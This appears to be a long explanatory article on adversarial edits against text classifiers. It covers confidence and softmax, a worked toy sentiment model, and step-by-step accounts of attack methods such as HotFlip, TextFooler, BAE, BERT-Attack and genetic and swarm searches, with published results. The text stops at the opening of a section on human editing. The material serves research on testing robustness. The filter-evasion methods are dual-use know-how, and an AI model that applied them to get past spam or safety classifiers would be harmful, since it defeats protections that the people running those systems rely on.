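# Adversarial Examples Against Text Classifiers: How Edits by People and Algorithms Lower a Model's Confidence

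## Text classifiers, confidence and adversarial edits

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a news story "sport" or "business". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and most assign each possible label a probability before choosing one. An adversarial edit is a change of wording that lowers the probability of the right label, although a human reader would still give the text that label. When such edits lead the classifier to choose a wrong label, the edited text is an adversarial example. The target classifier is the model whose prediction the editor wants to change.

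Researchers have studied these edits since 2004, at first on spam filters. Some want to find a system's weak points before anyone exploits them. Others use the edits to test how much language a model has learned.

### From words to a label

A classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The simplest models then look up a number, called a weight, for each token and add up the weights. Neural networks use more steps. The film-review classifier that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built for *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* had a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, with one shared entry for all other words. The dictionary turned each word into an integer, and a table turned each integer into 128 coordinates, the word's embedding. A recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from word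 to word, then processed the embeddings in order. The model averaged the network's outputs, and a last layer, the softmax, produced two probabilities.

Softmax converts a classifier's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, with one logit per label. The probability of label c is e^(logit of c) divided by the sum of e^(logit) over all labels. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. This difference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 3 mean odds of about 20 to 1. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, which in work on edits is normally the label of the original text.

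A threshold turns the probability into a label. With two labels it is usually 0.5, or log-odds of zero, but the classifier's owner can choose another value. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) derived a spam filter's threshold from the penalties for its mistakes. The filter gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for a missed spam message and lost ten for a blocked legitimate message. Under this scoring, it should call a message spam only when the odds exceed 11 to 2, a probability of 0.846. Raising the ten-point penalty to 1,000 raises the threshold to 0.998. The filter then missed 165 of 481 unedited spam messages, up from 94.

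### A toy sentiment model

A simple linear sentiment model might give weight to only a few words, such as -2.5 for "dreadful", -1.5 for "boring" and +1.0 for "funny". The review "The plot is dreadful and the middle is boring, but the dog is funny" then scores -3.0, because its other words have zero weight. This score, s, is the log-odds that the review is positive, so the model's confidence that it is negative is 1 / (1 + e^s), or 0.953.

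Now an editor replaces "dreadful" with "dire". Readers find the two words about equally harsh, but "dire" has a weight of only -0.4 in the model, perhaps because few training reviews contained it. Then the editor replaces "boring" with "slow", which has a weight of -0.3.

| Wording | Score | Confidence in "negative" | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful, boring, funny | -3.0 | 0.953 | negative |
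| dire, boring, funny | -0.9 | 0.711 | negative |
| dire, slow, funny | +0.3 | 0.426 | positive |

The first swap moves the score by 2.1 and the second by only 1.2. Yet confidence falls by 0.242 at the first swap and by 0.285 at the second. The reason is the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. Its slope at confidence p is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.045 at 0.953, to 0.21 at 0.711, and to at most 0.25, at the midpoint. Where the classifier is nearly certain the curve is almost flat, and a large change in the score barely shows. (The same factor appears in the gradient that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, derived for neural networks with this kind of output.)

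The order of the swaps matters for the same reason. If the editor swaps "boring" first, confidence drops by just 0.095, to 0.858, and swapping "dire" then lowers it by 0.432. The drop in confidence therefore depends on the confidence before the swap as well as on the words swapped. The change in log-odds depends only on the words swapped, at least in a linear model, where each word contributes independently of its neighbours.

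Neural classifiers are not linear, but their final step uses the same kind of curve. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) edited an encyclopedia entry about roads in Boston that a neural classifier had labeled "Building" with 83.7% confidence. Three edits, each made separately, lowered that figure by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 points, and none changed the label. When all three were combined, the classifier gave the entry 95.7% "Means of Transportation", leaving at most 4.3% for "Building". That is a drop of at least 79.4 points, compared with 54.9 for the separate drops added together. This is a single example, and the edits may also have reinforced one another inside the network, but the result fits the pattern expected from the curve.

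### A formal definition

Write x for the original text, y for its true label and A(x) for the set of versions that the editor may produce. The strongest adversarial edit is

x* = argmin P(y | x′), over all x′ in A(x),

that is, the allowed version to which the classifier gives the lowest probability of the true label. Weaker adversarial edits are the other members of A(x) with a probability below that of the original. Since the curve from score to probability never turns back, an editor of a two-label model can work on the score instead. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, states the problem for linear classifiers in just that form, as the minimum of a weighted sum over the allowed changes.

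The choice of x* depends on A(x), which may contain every text within a maximum distance of the original, as in Biggio and colleagues' definition, or every text that differs by at most a certain number of synonym swaps. If the toy editor may use only one of the two swaps above, x* is the "dire" version at 0.711, and no allowed edit flips the label. If it may use both, x* is the version at 0.426.

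Some authors instead require a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a penalty to each word change and looked for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that closes the gap between score and threshold. In the toy model that gap is 3.0 and the swaps are worth 2.1 and 1.2, so flipping the label takes both swaps. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, accept any wrong label as long as a computed similarity between the original and edited texts stays above a set minimum. Their method, TextFooler, has become a standard test.

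An edit can lower a classifier's confidence considerably without changing the label. When Liang and colleagues deleted the word "British" from an entry about a television series, the classifier's confidence in "Film" fell from 95.5% to 60.5%, but the label stayed the same. Such an edit is harmless if only the label counts, but not if someone ranks texts by probability or sends the doubtful ones to a human reader. It also moves the text to the steep part of the confidence curve, where the next edit has a larger effect.

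Biggio and colleagues point out that a text which only just crosses the boundary is easy to catch again with a slightly different threshold. For example, the toy review at 0.426 becomes "negative" again if the threshold is 0.40. They therefore argue for minimising the score as far as the limits allow instead of stopping at the first wrong label.

Some edits lower confidence by changing the true label. If the editor replaces "dreadful" with "superb", which has a weight of +2.0, confidence in "negative" drops to 0.182, lower than it fell with the two synonyms. But the review now praises the plot and most readers would call it positive, so the classifier has made no mistake. Text is more prone to this problem than images are. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, observe that imperceptible noise doesn't change the content of a picture,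 whereas changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They therefore required that a human would still judge the original answer correct. An edited text has validity if it keeps its meaning and true label and still reads as acceptable language. Validity depends on human judgement, which a computed similarity can only approximate.

### What the editor can see

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide an editor's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (how the input becomes numbers), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An editor with white-box access knows all four and can compute the gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input number. White-box tests therefore show how vulnerable a classifier is in the worst case.

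An editor with grey-box access typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. The editor usually collects similar data and trains a surrogate model, a stand-in that can be inspected freely. An editor with black-box access can only submit texts, each called a query, and see what the classifier returns. Biggio and Roli note that even this editor knows something about the classifier. For example, anyone who knows that a classifier sorts film reviews can guess roughly what its training data looked like.

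Some black-box systems return probabilities, and others return only a label. In the toy model, an editor who sees probabilities learns at once that "dire" was a good choice, while one who sees only labels learns nothing from that swap, since the answer is "negative" before and after. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, nevertheless proved that labels can be enough against a linear classifier. If every feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally, an editor who starts with one example of each class can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their experiments on two spam filters, the typical disguise needed 10% to 17% more changes than the smallest possible one. These figures exclude the runs in which the method never found a starting point,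 which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is accuracy after attack, the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after an editor has tried to make it mislabel each one. Jin and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used neural language model, on short film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% before the attack to 11.5% after it. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label changed. If the editor attacks only the reviews that the model had labeled correctly, those figures give a success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 87%. The two measures have different denominators, so readers need to convert a success rate from one paper before comparing it with an accuracy from another.

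Neither figure means much without the number of words changed and queries made. The attack on short reviews, which average 20 words, changed 16.7% of the words and took 166 queries per review. On longer reviews, which average 215 words, the attack lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% and changed only 6.1% of the words, but it needed 1,134 queries. Lowd and Meek, using only a filter's labels and not its probabilities, needed a median of about 25,000 queries against one of their filters with a list of 1,000 common words, and 261,000 with a list of 23,000. They were looking for a disguise that took close to the fewest changes, not just any edit that changed the label, so the difference in query counts doesn't cleanly measure how much seeing probabilities helps an editor.

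Change in confidence captures the effect of edits that don't change the predicted label. However, the curve that converts log-odds to confidence distorts the size of that effect. For example, a fall from 0.953 to 0.711 looks smaller than a fall from 0.711 to 0.426, but it requires a larger change in log-odds. The change in log-odds is therefore a fairer measure for comparing edits across texts.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen negative review gets a higher "negative" probability than a randomly chosen positive one. If two negative reviews score 0.953 and 0.80 and two positive ones score 0.60 and 0.30, all four negative-positive pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1, even though a threshold of 0.5 mislabels the positive review at 0.60. If edits then lower the first negative review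 to 0.426, it falls below that positive review, only three of the four pairs remain in order, and the AUC drops to 0.75. A new threshold can correct all the labels only if every negative review still scores above every positive one.

### Why high confidence is not robustness

Two reviews can get the same confidence but differ in robustness, because confidence depends on the score and robustness depends on how far the allowed edits can move it. A second review might also score -3.0, but through ten mildly negative words at -0.3 each. If the best available synonym for each weighs -0.2, swapping all ten brings the score to -2.0 and the confidence to 0.881, and the label stays the same. Before any edits, the model was just as confident about the "dreadful" review, whose label flipped after two swaps.

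Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained DeBERTa, a neural language model related to BERT, on film reviews. On ordinary reviews its average confidence was 97% and its accuracy 89%, so it was already overconfident. TextFooler cut the accuracy to 18%. Another word-swapping attack cut it to 20%, yet the model's average confidence in its chosen labels was still 86%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier reported wrong answers with high confidence and attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

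Extreme confidence can also hide the weakness. A developer can divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature below 1 pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 without changing any label. At a temperature of 0.1, the three toy scores become -30, -9 and +3. The confidence after "dire" is then 0.9999, and an editor who watches the probabilities may well conclude that the swap did nothing. The second swap still flips the label, with confidence in "negative" at 0.047. When Raina and colleagues made their film-review model overconfident in this way, its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 18% to 54%. They then searched for edits with the temperature set back to a sensible value and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident model, whose accuracy was again 18%.

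High accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show that a classifier can withstand adversarial edits. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy, then applied a short, fixed list of surface changes to a few messages. No message went from "spam" to "legitimate", and the model detected one spam message that it had missed before the edit. This is reassuring about those particular changes, but it is little evidence of what an editor could achieve by adapting each change to the model's answers. The researchers themselves warn against inferring robustness from accuracy on unedited text.

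### From spam filters to neural networks

The field began with email spam filtering, which Dalvi and colleagues treated as a game in which the filter and the spammer respond to each other. They gave the simulated spammer complete knowledge of the filter. With up to 20 synonym swaps per message, the number of missed spam messages rose from 94 to 408 out of 481. A filter designed to account for the swaps missed 164. A year later, Lowd and Meek, who considered complete knowledge unrealistic, had the attacker learn about the filter by sending it queries instead.

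The term "adversarial examples" comes from research on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used it for pictures that a network misclassified after changes too small to see, although it had recognised the originals. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the effect was not a quirk of one model. Interest then grew so fast that many papers date the subject from 2014. Biggio and Roli object that this work rediscovered much that the spam researchers already knew.

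The image methods did not transfer directly to text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. The embeddings of real words are scattered points, and most positions between them correspond to no word. Papernot and colleagues computed the direction in which a word's embedding should move, then substituted the dictionary word closest to that direction. By changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 words, they made their network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. The edits damaged the language, as when the method replaced "I" with "Excellent" in a negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one".

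Jia and Liang added a sentence to the text instead of rewording it. They tested reading comprehension models, which answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph, and the added sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. The average score of sixteen published models, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell too, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but only to 89.2% when the added sentence was chosen at random rather than as the worst of several for the model. Jia and Liang concluded that the reading models were overstable, failing to react to differences that changed the meaning entirely, whereas image classifiers are oversensitive and react to changes that mean nothing.

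## How algorithms search for edits that lower the score

Suppose a review has ten replaceable words, each with eight acceptable alternatives. Counting the original, each word has nine possible forms, so the review has 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions. A program that sent the classifier 1,000 versions a second would need about 40 days to try them all. With 40 replaceable words, the number of versions has 39 digits. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general count as (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T alternatives each, subtracting 1 to exclude the unedited text.

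If ten words each have eight alternatives, the text has about 3.5 billion possible versions. With a linear model, an editor can find the best alternative for each word separately, which takes only 80 comparisons. In a neural network, the effect of a swap depends on the other words, so the ten best single swaps may not make the best combination. Practical methods therefore test a small, well-chosen share of the versions. They can miss one that would have changed the label, so a failed attack does not prove that no such version exists.

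Yoo and colleagues distinguish between the search space (which edits a method allows), the search algorithm (the order in which it tries them) and the number of queries allowed. They complain that papers that introduce a new algorithm have often changed the allowed edits too, so readers can't tell which change raised the success rate.

### Following the gradient

An editor with white-box access can estimate the effect of every swap without trying any of them. The best-known method is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed for character-level classifiers and then adapted to words.

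The method starts from the loss, J = −ln P(y | x), which rises as confidence in the right label y falls. It represents the word at each position as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every word in the dictionary. The entry for the word actually present is 1 and all the others are 0. Swapping word a for word b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. For small changes, the change in a function is roughly the change in each input multiplied by the derivative for that input, so

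change in J ≈ (derivative for b's entry) − (derivative for a's entry).

A word-level network turns the one-hot vector into an embedding by looking it up in a table. By the chain rule, the derivative for b's entry is the dot product of b's embedding, e_b, with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The rule then becomes

change in J ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

A swap gets a high value if the step from a to b is long and points in a direction that raises the loss. HotFlip chooses the position and new word with the highest value. It gets g for every position at once from one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that without the approximation, the editor would need a forward pass for every possible swap.

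The rule is exact for the toy sentiment model. Let each word's embedding be a single number, its weight. The score s is the sum of the weights, so its gradient with respect to every embedding is 1. For replacing "dreadful" with "dire", the rule gives a change in score of −0.4 − (−2.5) = 2.1, which is the actual change. It also gives the correct change for replacing "boring" with "slow", 1.2. A linear model's score has the same slope everywhere, so the slope at the original text is enough to calculate the effect of any swap exactly.

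Even in this model, however, the loss is a curve. For the label "negative" it equals ln(1 + e^s), and its slope is 1 minus the confidence, or 0.047 for the original review. The rule therefore predicts that "dire" will raise the loss by 2.1 × 0.047, or 0.10. The true rise is 0.29, because the curve gets steeper as s increases. This error is harmless in the toy model because the rule uses the same slope for every swap and so still puts them in the right order. In a deep network, every layer has bends that affect some words more than others, so the rule can also get the order wrong.

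Words can also interact. A neural version of the toy model might subtract an extra 1.5 when "dire" and "slow" appear together. Starting from the original review, the rule would still give 2.1 and 1.2, and each estimate would be correct on its own. But the two swaps together would raise the score by only 1.8, and the review would stay "negative" with a confidence of 0.769. HotFlip limits such errors by computing a new gradient after each swap. With "dire" in place, the estimate for "slow" falls to −0.3, so the search chooses a different swap. HotFlip also uses beam search, which keeps several of the best partly edited texts at each step instead of only one. With a beam of b texts and r swaps, this takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes.

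Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level network that sorted news stories into four topics. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, and for more than 90% of the stories it found a version that the classifier mislabeled with at least 90% confidence. In one story, changing a single letter in "mood" switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

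HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples against a word-level classifier of film reviews, using one or two swaps per review. That was 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. HotFlip allowed a swap only if the two words had very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it excluded stop words (common function words such as "the"). These strict rules probably explain the low figure better than any weakness in the gradient, since later methods with looser rules and more swaps changed the classification of most reviews on similar networks.

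However, the edits need some restriction to keep the text readable. Liang and colleagues added gradient noise to an encyclopedia entry about a motorcycle, as researchers do with images. The classifier's label changed to "Company", but the text became an unreadable string of letters. They then used gradients only to find influential phrases. In each training text, they marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients, selected the words that contained at least three of them, and counted which phrases were most common in each category. The top phrase for "Building" was "historic". Inserting that one word into an entry about Uganda's stock exchange changed the classifier's prediction from "Company" with 99.7% confidence to "Building" with 88.6% confidence.

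*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients on text in another way. The program encodes a sentence as a vector, moves the vector by gradient descent until the classifier gives the wrong label that the editor wants, and decodes the result into words. Decoding requires choosing one word at each position, and that choice has no gradient, so during the search the program uses a weighted blend of words, which it gradually sharpens towards a single word. The encoder and decoder follow the sentence's grammatical structure, which preserves the grammar but not always the meaning. For example, "I had an emergency situation" became "I had an appalled situation". Wang and colleagues add the new sentence to the text and leave the original words unchanged.

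### TextFooler, step by step

An editor with black-box access can't see the model's gradients but can delete a word and measure how the model's confidence changes. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, builds on this idea.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far confidence in the original label falls. This fall is the word's saliency. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label.
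2. It sorts the words by saliency and removes stop words from the list.
3. For the word at the top, it collects up to 50 synonyms. These are the nearest words in a table of embeddings that its makers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.
4. It discards synonyms with a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining one into the text and discards those that lower a computed sentence similarity too far.
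5. It queries the classifier with each version that is left. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the version with the lowest confidence and goes back to step 3 with the next word.

In the toy review, deleting "dreadful" lowers confidence in "negative" by 0.330 and deleting "boring" lowers it by 0.135. Deleting "funny" raises it by 0.029, and deleting any other word has no effect. TextFooler therefore first replaces "dreadful" with "dire", then "boring" with "slow", and stops because the label has changed. For a ten-word review with eight alternatives per word, TextFooler needs at most 91 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and 80 for the substitutions.

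Ranking words by saliency can put a less useful edit first, because a word's contribution to the score may differ from how much a synonym can lower it. If the only synonym for "dreadful", the top-ranked word, were "awful", with a weight of −2.4, replacing "dreadful" would change the score by 0.1, while replacing "boring" could still change it by 1.2. A variant called probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) therefore multiplies each word's saliency by the largest fall in the score that any of its substitutes achieves. It has to try every substitute before ranking the words, so it uses more queries.

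TextFooler is best known for its results against BERT, but older networks did even worse. A convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, fell from 78.0% accuracy to 2.8% on short film reviews. On long reviews it fell from 89.2% to zero after changes to only 3.5% of the words, and a recurrent network fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. The attack was limited by a check on sentence similarity. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy on short reviews after the attack dropped from 11.5% to 6.2%. With the check, for instance, TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" rather than "mise".

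Jin and colleagues also tested the ranking by choosing words at random instead. With the same share of words changed, BERT's accuracy on short reviews was 68.3% with random choice and 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller difference. In one of their tests on short film reviews, a random order succeeded on 48.8% of the texts and a deletion ranking on 53.6%. Their random search could continue until it had tried every word, whereas Jin and colleagues limited theirs to a fixed share of the text. Together, these results suggest that ranking mostly reduces the number of edits needed, and that an editor willing to change many words loses little without it.

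### Populations, swarms and beams

Once TextFooler replaces a word, it never changes that word again. If it has chosen "dire", it keeps "dire" even when that word combines badly with every available substitute for "boring". Several methods avoid this problem by developing many versions of the text in parallel.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 60 copies of the review, each with one word replaced. To replace a word, it takes up to eight neighbours from an embedding table, keeps the four that fit the context best according to a language model, and uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. That probability is the copy's fitness. To make the next generation, the algorithm repeatedly picks two parents, with fitter copies more likely to be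 chosen, and builds a child by taking each word at random from either parent. It then replaces one more word in the child. The search ends when the classifier mislabels a copy or after 20 generations.

Against a recurrent network with 90% accuracy on film reviews, the attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it replaced three uses of "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes, and the network's prediction went from 78.0% "negative" to 59.8% "positive". A simpler search that made the same kind of replacement one at a time, without a population, succeeded on only 52%, but it was a weak baseline because it picked its words at random. TextFooler later reached a 99.7% success rate on the same kind of network and changed 5.1% of the words, although Yoo and colleagues object that the two methods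 used different filters.

Particle-swarm search, which Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) applied to text in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, also works with 60 versions at once, called particles. The search records the best wording each particle has had so far and the best that any particle has had. In every round, a particle may copy words from either. Early on, it copies mostly from its own best version, which keeps the swarm spread out, and later mostly from the shared one. Random replacements add new words, but less often as the text moves away from the original. The chance of a replacement is 60% when a fifth of the words differ and zero when half do.

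Zang and colleagues also changed the source of substitutes to HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by about 2,000 basic units of meaning. They treated words with the same description as interchangeable. On short film reviews, this gave about 11 substitutes per word, compared with about 3 from a thesaurus or from embeddings. But some of HowNet's substitutes, such as "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham" for "pie", change what a review describes, even though they may not change its sentiment.

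Their experiments tested the two changes separately and together. Against BERT on short film reviews, a greedy search with embedding-based substitutes succeeded on 56.2% of the texts. Changing only the substitutes to HowNet raised this to 74.8%, and changing only the search to particle swarm raised it to 74.4%. Making both changes raised it to 91.2%. However, the greedy search in this comparison ranked the words once and then worked down the list. Yoo and colleagues also tested a more thorough greedy search that reconsiders all the remaining words after every swap, and it closed most of the gap with particle-swarm search. Their results for BERT on short film reviews, with HowNet substitutes and strict similarity rules, were as follows.

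| Search algorithm | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 |
| Deletion ranking, as in TextFooler | 53.6% | 59 |
| PWWS ranking | 73.6% | 205 |
| Greedy, all words reconsidered after each swap | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 |

The particle swarm gained 3.8 points over the thorough greedy search but used almost ten times as many queries. The genetic algorithm looks even worse, since it beat the eight-version beam search in only one of 15 such comparisons and needed more queries in 11.

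A ranking method needs a number of queries proportional to the number of words, while a greedy search that reconsiders every word at each step needs a number proportional to its square. For ten words with eight alternatives each, the greedy search tries at most 440 substitutions (80 + 72 + 64 and so on down to 8), which is still manageable. On longer customer reviews, the deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with 364 queries per review, and the particle swarm succeeded on 96.6% with 62,346.

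The choice of allowed edits mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The thorough greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of the short reviews with embedding-based substitutes, compared with 78.6% with substitutes from HowNet. The success rate of the deletion ranking fell to 17.0% with embedding-based substitutes. TextFooler ranks words in the same way and also takes its synonyms from embeddings, but it had changed the label of 87% of the short reviews that BERT got right. Yoo and colleagues had raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.7 to 0.9 and used a different check on whole sentences. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging a classifier unless the rules for acceptable edits are also reported.

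All these methods require the classifier's probabilities, not just its labels. The method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) needs only labels because it starts from a text that the classifier already gets wrong. To create this text, it picks 30% of the word positions at random and fills them with synonyms until the label changes. It then puts original words back for as long as the label stays wrong, beginning with those that make the text most similar to the original. A genetic algorithm improves the text further.

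### Language models as a source of substitutes

A synonym list contains the same replacements for a word whatever sentence it appears in, so some don't fit. TextFooler, for example, changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". An alternative is to use a masked language model, a network trained to fill gaps in a text from the words on both sides. Its suggestions usually fit the grammar and context. Researchers first trained BERT this way, then trained it further as a classifier.

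*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, then hides the top-ranked word and uses BERT to predict the 50 most likely replacements. A replacement can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. BERT may well predict "bad" for the last word of "the food was good", for example, so BAE keeps TextFooler's filters for part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one. For the review about delights and surprises, insertions produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the classifier labeled negative even though the added adjectives are positive.

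Using BERT's suggestions as substitutes did not by itself make the attack stronger. TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 85.3% to 30.7%, while BAE lowered it only to 44.1% when limited to replacing words. When BAE could replace a word and also insert one beside it, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may barely affect a classifier built from the same network. That can't be a general rule, because another attack that used BERT's suggestions against a BERT classifier did better than TextFooler.

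*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a mask only to measure saliency. To find substitutes for a word, it gives BERT the complete text with that word still in place, because masking the word would leave too many possibilities open. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but BERT tends to suggest words closer to "cat" when it is left in. This also saves computation, because a single pass through BERT produces suggestions for every position. The method then removes stop words from the suggestions and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms.

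On long film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries per review. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries. The genetic attack reduced it to 45.7% with 6,493 queries, but was tested on only 50 reviews. BERT-Attack thus lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler but used less than half as many queries, though this count excludes the computation done by BERT-Attack's own copy of BERT. BAE discards any substitute that changes the part of speech or lowers sentence similarity below 0.8, while BERT-Attack relies mainly on BERT's predictions of which words fit. This difference may explain why similar methods gave such different results.

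### Rewriting longer passages

Language models can also fill gaps of several words, so a method can rephrase text instead of swapping one word at a time. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) built on this in *R&R*, short for "rewrite and rollback". They also wanted to avoid two problems with searches that always take the swap with the strongest effect on the classifier. Such searches tend to change the words that carry the meaning, and they miss changes that have no effect alone but work in combination.

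In each rewriting step, the program hides three neighbouring words at random and replaces them with two, three or four new ones. BERT proposes the words, and a second set of weights favours those that bring back the meaning of the hidden passage. The program then gives the new text a critique score with three penalties:

C = 5 × min(1 − perplexity ratio, 0) + 20 × min(similarity − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(classifier margin, 0).

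Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The ratio compares the new text's perplexity with the original's, so the first penalty applies to clumsy language. The second applies when the new text's similarity to the original is below 0.95. The classifier margin is the log probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the right label, so the third penalty applies until the label changes. In the toy model, this margin is the score. The original review scores −3.0 and has a penalty of 6.0, and the version with "dire" has a penalty of 1.8. The best possible C is zero.

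The program accepts every rewrite that raises C. If a rewrite lowers C by d, the program accepts it with probability e^(−d). For example, a fall in similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers C by one point, so a rewrite with no other effect would have a 37% chance of acceptance. This lets the search pass through slightly worse texts to reach better ones. When Xu and colleagues allowed only improvements, the success rate fell.

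After every ten rewriting steps, the program does a rollback to remove changes that the attack doesn't need. It lists the single-word edits that would turn the current text back into the original, and makes each one that leaves the classifier's label wrong. The rollback may damage the grammar, but later rewrites can repair it. The process runs on 50 copies of the text for up to 200 steps and stops when the classifier mislabels half of them.

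With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the method succeeded against BERT on 63.4% of short film reviews, compared with 26.0% for TextFooler and 48.4% for CLARE, which uses a masked language model to change one word at a time. Some of the changes were tiny, such as replacing "the impressive cast list" with "this impressive cast list", which turned the label positive for a review that called a film "pure junk". But the search is slow, taking 15.8 seconds per review on a graphics processor, compared with 0.45 for TextFooler. It can also require 10,000 queries if it runs 50 copies for 200 steps each. This is a major drawback for anyone with a limited number of queries, though it matters little to developers who test their own model.

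### An evolutionary attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a newer genetic algorithm that stores each version of a text as a list of changes to the original. To create a new change, it hides a random word and searches an embedding table for words that fit the context of up to four words on either side. It then selects the one that moves the classifier furthest towards a wrong label. A child inherits each change from its parents with a probability of one half.

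The researchers compared it with BAE and with A2T, a method that ranks words by gradient, on short film reviews.

| Target classifier | Accuracy before | After A2T | After BAE | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| Recurrent network | 77.9% | 38.6% | 25.0% | 7.0% |
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |

GAversary's edits were less restricted than those of the other attacks. It does not check part of speech or sentence similarity, and against BERT it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. It also made about twice as many queries as BAE. Several of its texts contained plain mistakes, such as "per" in place of "the". The comparison therefore has the flaw that Yoo and colleagues described six years earlier: the search algorithm and the allowed edits both changed, so either could explain the lower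 accuracy. BERT was much more robust on news stories, which average about twice as many words, and kept an accuracy of 73.2%.

The figures also don't show that attacks on these classifiers have become stronger. In 2020, TextFooler had already lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews further, with fewer words changed and both filters in place. The models attacked in the 2026 study are also old. BERT dates from 2018, and the other two designs are older. Singh and colleagues mention large language models only as a possible source of better substitutes. Neither their experiments nor the earlier ones tested a large language model that classifies texts by following written instructions, and success rates against BERT don't reliably predict how such a classifier would perform under attack.

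## How people edit text to lower a classifier's confidence

People can search for adversarial edits by hand. The editor reads the text, changes something, looks at the classifier's new confidence, and keeps the change, undoes it or tries something else. This requires only black-box access, and each round takes one query.

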